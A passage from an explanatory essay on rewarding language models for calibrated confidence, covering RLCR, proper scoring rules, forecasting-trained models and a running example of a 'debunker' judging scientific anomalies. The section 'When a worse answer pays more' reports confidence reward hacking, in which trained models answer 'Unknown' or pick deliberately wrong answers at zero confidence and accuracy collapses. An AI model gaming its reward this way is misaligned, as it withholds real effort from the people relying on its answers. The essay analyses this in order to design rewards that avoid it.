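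The remedy is to subtract the average and skip the division. Ye and colleagues compared training with and without the division. The division made the probabilities worse but barely changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

### Rewarding an answer and a confidence together

The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is verdict pay again. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term. The model gives an answer and its confidence c that the answer is right, and the reward is

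z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

Their theorem has two parts. For any answer, the model earns the most on average by stating the answer's true chance of being right, p. And among honestly rated answers, the one most likely to be right earns the most. The first part follows from the propriety of the Brier score. For the second, the expected reward at c = p is

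p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises with p, so the model has no reason to prefer a worse answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained separate models on 15,000 mathematics problems. In the table, calibration error is the average absolute gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. AUC again measures discrimination, here between right and wrong answers.

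| Test questions | Reward in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

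After training on correctness alone, the model's confidences separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. On HotpotQA, prompting the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

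The results are less reassuring on unfamiliar questions, where a calibration error of 0.21, though much better than 0.46, still means stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average. A debunker will face unfamiliar questions whenever a laboratory installs a new instrument. On mathematics, a second model trained only to judge the first one's answers had the same calibration error as RLCR but a higher AUC (0.78 versus 0.67), which may justify running two models when ranking claims.

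Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a larger loss of accuracy when they reran RLCR on mathematics. The same Qwen model got 54.8% of problems right after RLCR, compared with 56.9% after training on correctness alone. With a Llama model, the figures were 52.1% and 59.5%. Lee and Lee were testing a rival method, which also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning, and their test set included harder competition problems. But the seven-point loss with Llama is too large to ignore, and it suggests that a trained model can lose accuracy even though, according to the theorem, the reward gives it no incentive to.

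### What a debunker would learn to say

Suppose a laboratory uses RLCR to train the debunker in the running example, which states a verdict and its confidence in that verdict. If it reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is the square of that confidence. For a flagged claim, "artifact" with 56% confidence earns 0.31 and "discovery" with 44% confidence earns 0.19. For a dismissed claim, "artifact" with 98% confidence earns 0.96. The debunker therefore earns the highest expected reward by answering "artifact" on all 1,000 claims, with 56% confidence for flagged claims and 98% for dismissed ones.

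The informed debunker's expected score over the pool is 913.7, compared with 902.5 for a program that always answers "artifact, 95%". The lead of 11.2 is the same as under the Brier score alone, because both give the same verdicts and so receive the same 950 for correctness.

All the useful information is therefore in the stated probability. A reader who takes "artifact, 56%" to mean a 44% chance of a discovery can find the 68 claims worth testing, but someone who only counts verdicts will see 1,000 artifacts and conclude that the training failed. A debunker that can also pick out its 20 strongest flags would call those "discovery, 80%" and the other 48 "artifact, 71%".

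If the only choice is between "artifact" and "discovery", it is simpler to drop the verdict, ask for the probability of a discovery, and base the reward on its Brier score alone. The correctness term is useful when the debunker must also give a more specific answer, such as the cause of an artifact.

### When a worse answer pays more

Having the debunker name a cause creates a new way to game the reward, because it can choose a cause that is clearly wrong. Suppose its best explanation has a 30% chance of being right. Under the Brier score alone, offering that explanation with 30% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.21. Offering an absurd explanation with 0% confidence gives no penalty, because the explanation is certain to be wrong.

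Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They write the reward as f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, and prove that a model can't gain by giving a worse answer if two conditions hold:

f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c ≤ 0 for every c between 0 and 1

f(0) ≥ g(0)

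The first makes honest confidence the best report and ensures that f never falls and g never rises as confidence grows. The second compares the rewards for a right answer and a wrong one when the model has almost no confidence in either. Comparing them there is enough because the gap f(p) − g(p) is smallest when p, the chance of being right, is zero. With honest confidence, that gap is the rate at which the expected reward changes as p increases.

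RLCR only just passes, with f(0) = g(0) = 0. Doubling the weight on the Brier term makes f(0) = −1, so the modified reward fails. In the example with a 30% explanation, the honest answer earns 0.09 under RLCR but −0.12 with the doubled weight, and the absurd answer earns zero under both. Adding the logarithmic score to the correctness reward also fails, because the logarithmic penalty has no limit. Under this logarithmic reward, a model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. With the doubled Brier weight, the threshold is 50%.

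Tan and colleagues then trained small models to see whether they would find these loopholes. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions with two paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
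| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier weight doubled, the model's accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as would be expected if it were giving up on the questions it was least likely to get right. Some responses were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. A debunker that did this would stop trying to explain the most puzzling anomalies, which are the ones a laboratory most needs explained.

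How far a model will exploit a loophole is hard to predict. Doubling the Brier weight had little effect on one mathematics dataset but reduced accuracy to almost nothing on a harder one. A reward that meets the conditions can still train a model badly. One such reward, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, cut accuracy on the easier problems in the harder dataset from 53% to 33%. Reducing the logarithmic term to about a fifth of its usual weight avoided any visible hacking.

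A debunker could also list several explanations with a probability for each. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to do this by rewarding it for each right answer on the list and subtracting the average squared error of its confidences. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be right, the model's lists contained 0.77 right answers on average, against 0.65 when a model trained with ordinary RLCR answered three separate times. The accuracy of the single top answer fell from 55% to 43%. A list suits anomalies because the rival explanations are often known early. It would need entries for a real phenomenon and for causes nobody has thought of, or the debunker will divide all the probability among known faults.

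### Models trained on real outcomes

A debunker must learn from events that were uncertain when it made its forecast, unlike textbook questions, which have known answers. Researchers have trained models this way on news and current affairs. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that an ensemble of trained models beat frontier reasoning models of the time on accuracy and calibration. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with proper scoring rules, which improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model outperformed a Qwen model seven times its size.

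Ye and colleagues also trained their model to look for evidence. On several dates before each event was settled, it searched the news articles published so far, ran calculations and stated probabilities. The training set had 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, all later than the release of the underlying model, GLM-4.5-Air, so the model could not have memorized the outcomes. Its Brier score, which here adds up the errors over all possible answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of later questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. Giving every answer equal probability would have scored 0.771 on the first set and 0.680 on the second.

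To find the source of the improvement, Ye and colleagues gave evidence collected by one version of the model to the other. The trained version was better both at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities. This is encouraging for a debunker, whose job includes deciding which records to check. Scoring several dates produced 3,965 forecasts from the 1,028 events, but forecasts of the same event share one outcome, so they provide less information than forecasts of 3,965 separate events would.

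*FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents on questions that were still open and gave them the Brier reward once each question was settled. It saved the model after each of eight days of training and tested all eight versions on the same 500 questions. Forecasts improved over the eight days. A laboratory could use the same method only for claims that settle within days.

Experiments that run on a computer give results even faster. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trained a model to predict how much a change to a program would speed it up, using a reward for the right answer plus a Brier term. The training set left out changes that failed to run. A model trained this way learns to predict the speedup of programs that work, but can't be expected to predict how often programs fail. Similarly, a laboratory that left out inconclusive replications would train its debunker to estimate the chance of a discovery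 only among claims with clear results.

The newest of these forecasters doesn't use outcomes in its reward. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, argue that outcomes are slow and noisy and don't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on a five-part rubric that grades only the quality of the forecasting process. The model ranked second on both measures of FutureX, a forecasting benchmark. A rubric would let a laboratory train a debunker before any replication finishes, but it could also reward reasoning that only looks careful, such as checking OPERA's statistics several ways. A laboratory that uses a rubric should therefore keep testing the debunker on settled claims, as Chai and colleagues tested their model on settled questions.

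### Predicting the results of experiments

Forecasting scientific results is a different task from forecasting news. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 405 questions about results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Each question described the set-up and measurements and asked what the researchers had found. The models answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. Background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while notes the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it.

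The experts knew much better than the models when to trust their own answers. Their accuracy was about 5% on questions they considered impossible to answer without doing the experiment and about 80% on those they considered very feasible. The models' accuracy was about 20% whatever confidence or feasibility they reported. The experts' feasibility ratings also predicted the models' accuracy, so a laboratory might get more from a model's forecasts by asking an expert which ones to believe.

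These results are already dated. In April 2026 the leaderboard for Scale AI's *SciPredict* had Gemini 3 Pro in first place with 25.3%, and listed no model released in 2026. The models tested were general-purpose, had no special training in calibration, and couldn't search the web. The test shows that a laboratory shouldn't trust a model's stated confidence about an experiment without checking it. It doesn't show whether training on outcomes would improve that confidence.

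### When few outcomes are discoveries

Training needs examples of both artifacts and discoveries, but discoveries are rare in a pool of anomalies. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) explain why forecasting needs many examples even when outcomes are more balanced. Each question resolves only as "yes" or "no", so it takes many questions to tell a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%. Their software wrote 1,499 questions about current affairs, and 29% of those resolved as "yes", compared with 5% discoveries in the running example.

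The table shows roughly how much rarity matters. It gives the number of settled claims needed for the informed debunker's expected lead over a constant answer to reach two standard errors, if its skill stays the same.

| Share of discoveries | Average lead per claim (Brier) | Settled claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.090 | about 21 |
| 5% | 0.011 | about 380 |
| 1% | 0.0007 | about 2,550 |

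Training has to detect the same lead from the same rewards, so rarity slows it in a similar way. Finer distinctions take longer to learn. At a base rate of 5%, it takes about 860 claims before the rewards clearly favor giving the 20 strongest flags a higher probability than the other 48. Until then, the base rate is the easiest thing for the model to learn.

This may be too pessimistic, because a language model may already treat a signal present in only one detector as suspicious. The reward would then only need to teach it how much weight to give that evidence. But rewarding a rare success can reinforce bad reasoning. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) warn that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalizes whatever happened. The cleanest way to measure the effect of rarity would be to train the same model on pools that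 differ only in their share of discoveries.

### Training on past anomalies

A laboratory could train its debunker on the many past scientific anomalies that have already been resolved, instead of waiting for new ones to be. The model would receive the original claim and the data available at the time, then output a probability that the anomaly was an artifact, which could be scored immediately.

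*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly trained a model to read two research ideas and predict which had performed better in experiments. In early attempts, reinforcement learning alone led to consistent reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so the researchers first trained the model on written examples of reasoning. A debunker would probably need similar training before reinforcement learning.

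The biggest problem is that the answers may already be in the model's training data. Any large language model has been trained on text saying that BICEP2 saw dust and that OPERA had a loose cable. Rewarding it for correct verdicts on these cases teaches it to recall them, and it will look well calibrated until it is tested on new ones. Removing the names doesn't help much when the details are distinctive. Case descriptions can also leak the answer, because a writer who knows about OPERA's cable is more likely to mention cables.

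Sehwag and colleagues avoided the first kind of leak by using only papers published after March 2025, later than the models' training data. A laboratory can do the same with anomalies, but it should choose them by the date they were settled rather than the date they were reported. If it requires both dates to fall after the cutoff, it will get only claims that were settled quickly. If it also includes old claims that were settled recently, the mix of discoveries and artifacts should be about right, provided claims have arrived at a steady rate for long enough. The model may have read earlier arguments about the old claims, but anyone trying to debunk them would have read those arguments too.

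The pool also has too many famous cases. People publish discoveries, but they usually deal with an artifact by fixing a setting and deleting a plot, and the artifacts they do write about tend to be spectacular. A debunker trained on published cases would see far too many discoveries and learn little about the ordinary faults that make up most of its work.

This can badly distort the debunker's probabilities. Suppose half of the past cases are discoveries, and the debunker learns from them perfectly. It will state 94% for claims it flags and 29% for those it dismisses. In the running example, where the correct probabilities are 44% and 2%, its Brier score would be 0.122, more than twice as bad as the 0.0475 from always stating 5%. It would still rank the claims as well as before. Elkan's formula for a change of base rate would restore the correct probabilities only if past cases resemble new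 ones, which is doubtful when the past artifacts are the famous ones.

With that correction, it can be worthwhile for a laboratory to add extra discoveries to the training set, because the model then needs far fewer cases to learn to tell discoveries from artifacts. The laboratory would have to record how many it added, adjust the model's probabilities afterwards to reflect the usual share of discoveries, and check them on a pool of cases with that share.

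Good cases are also expensive to prepare. The 405 questions in SciPredict cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert time, or about $830 and 18 hours each. At that rate, a training set the size of the running example would cost about $830,000, and at a natural base rate it would contain only 50 discoveries. A laboratory's own records would be cheaper and closer to the claims its debunker will judge, provided the laboratory keeps the dull cases, saves the data as they stood when each claim arose, and includes some claims it selected at random for testing.
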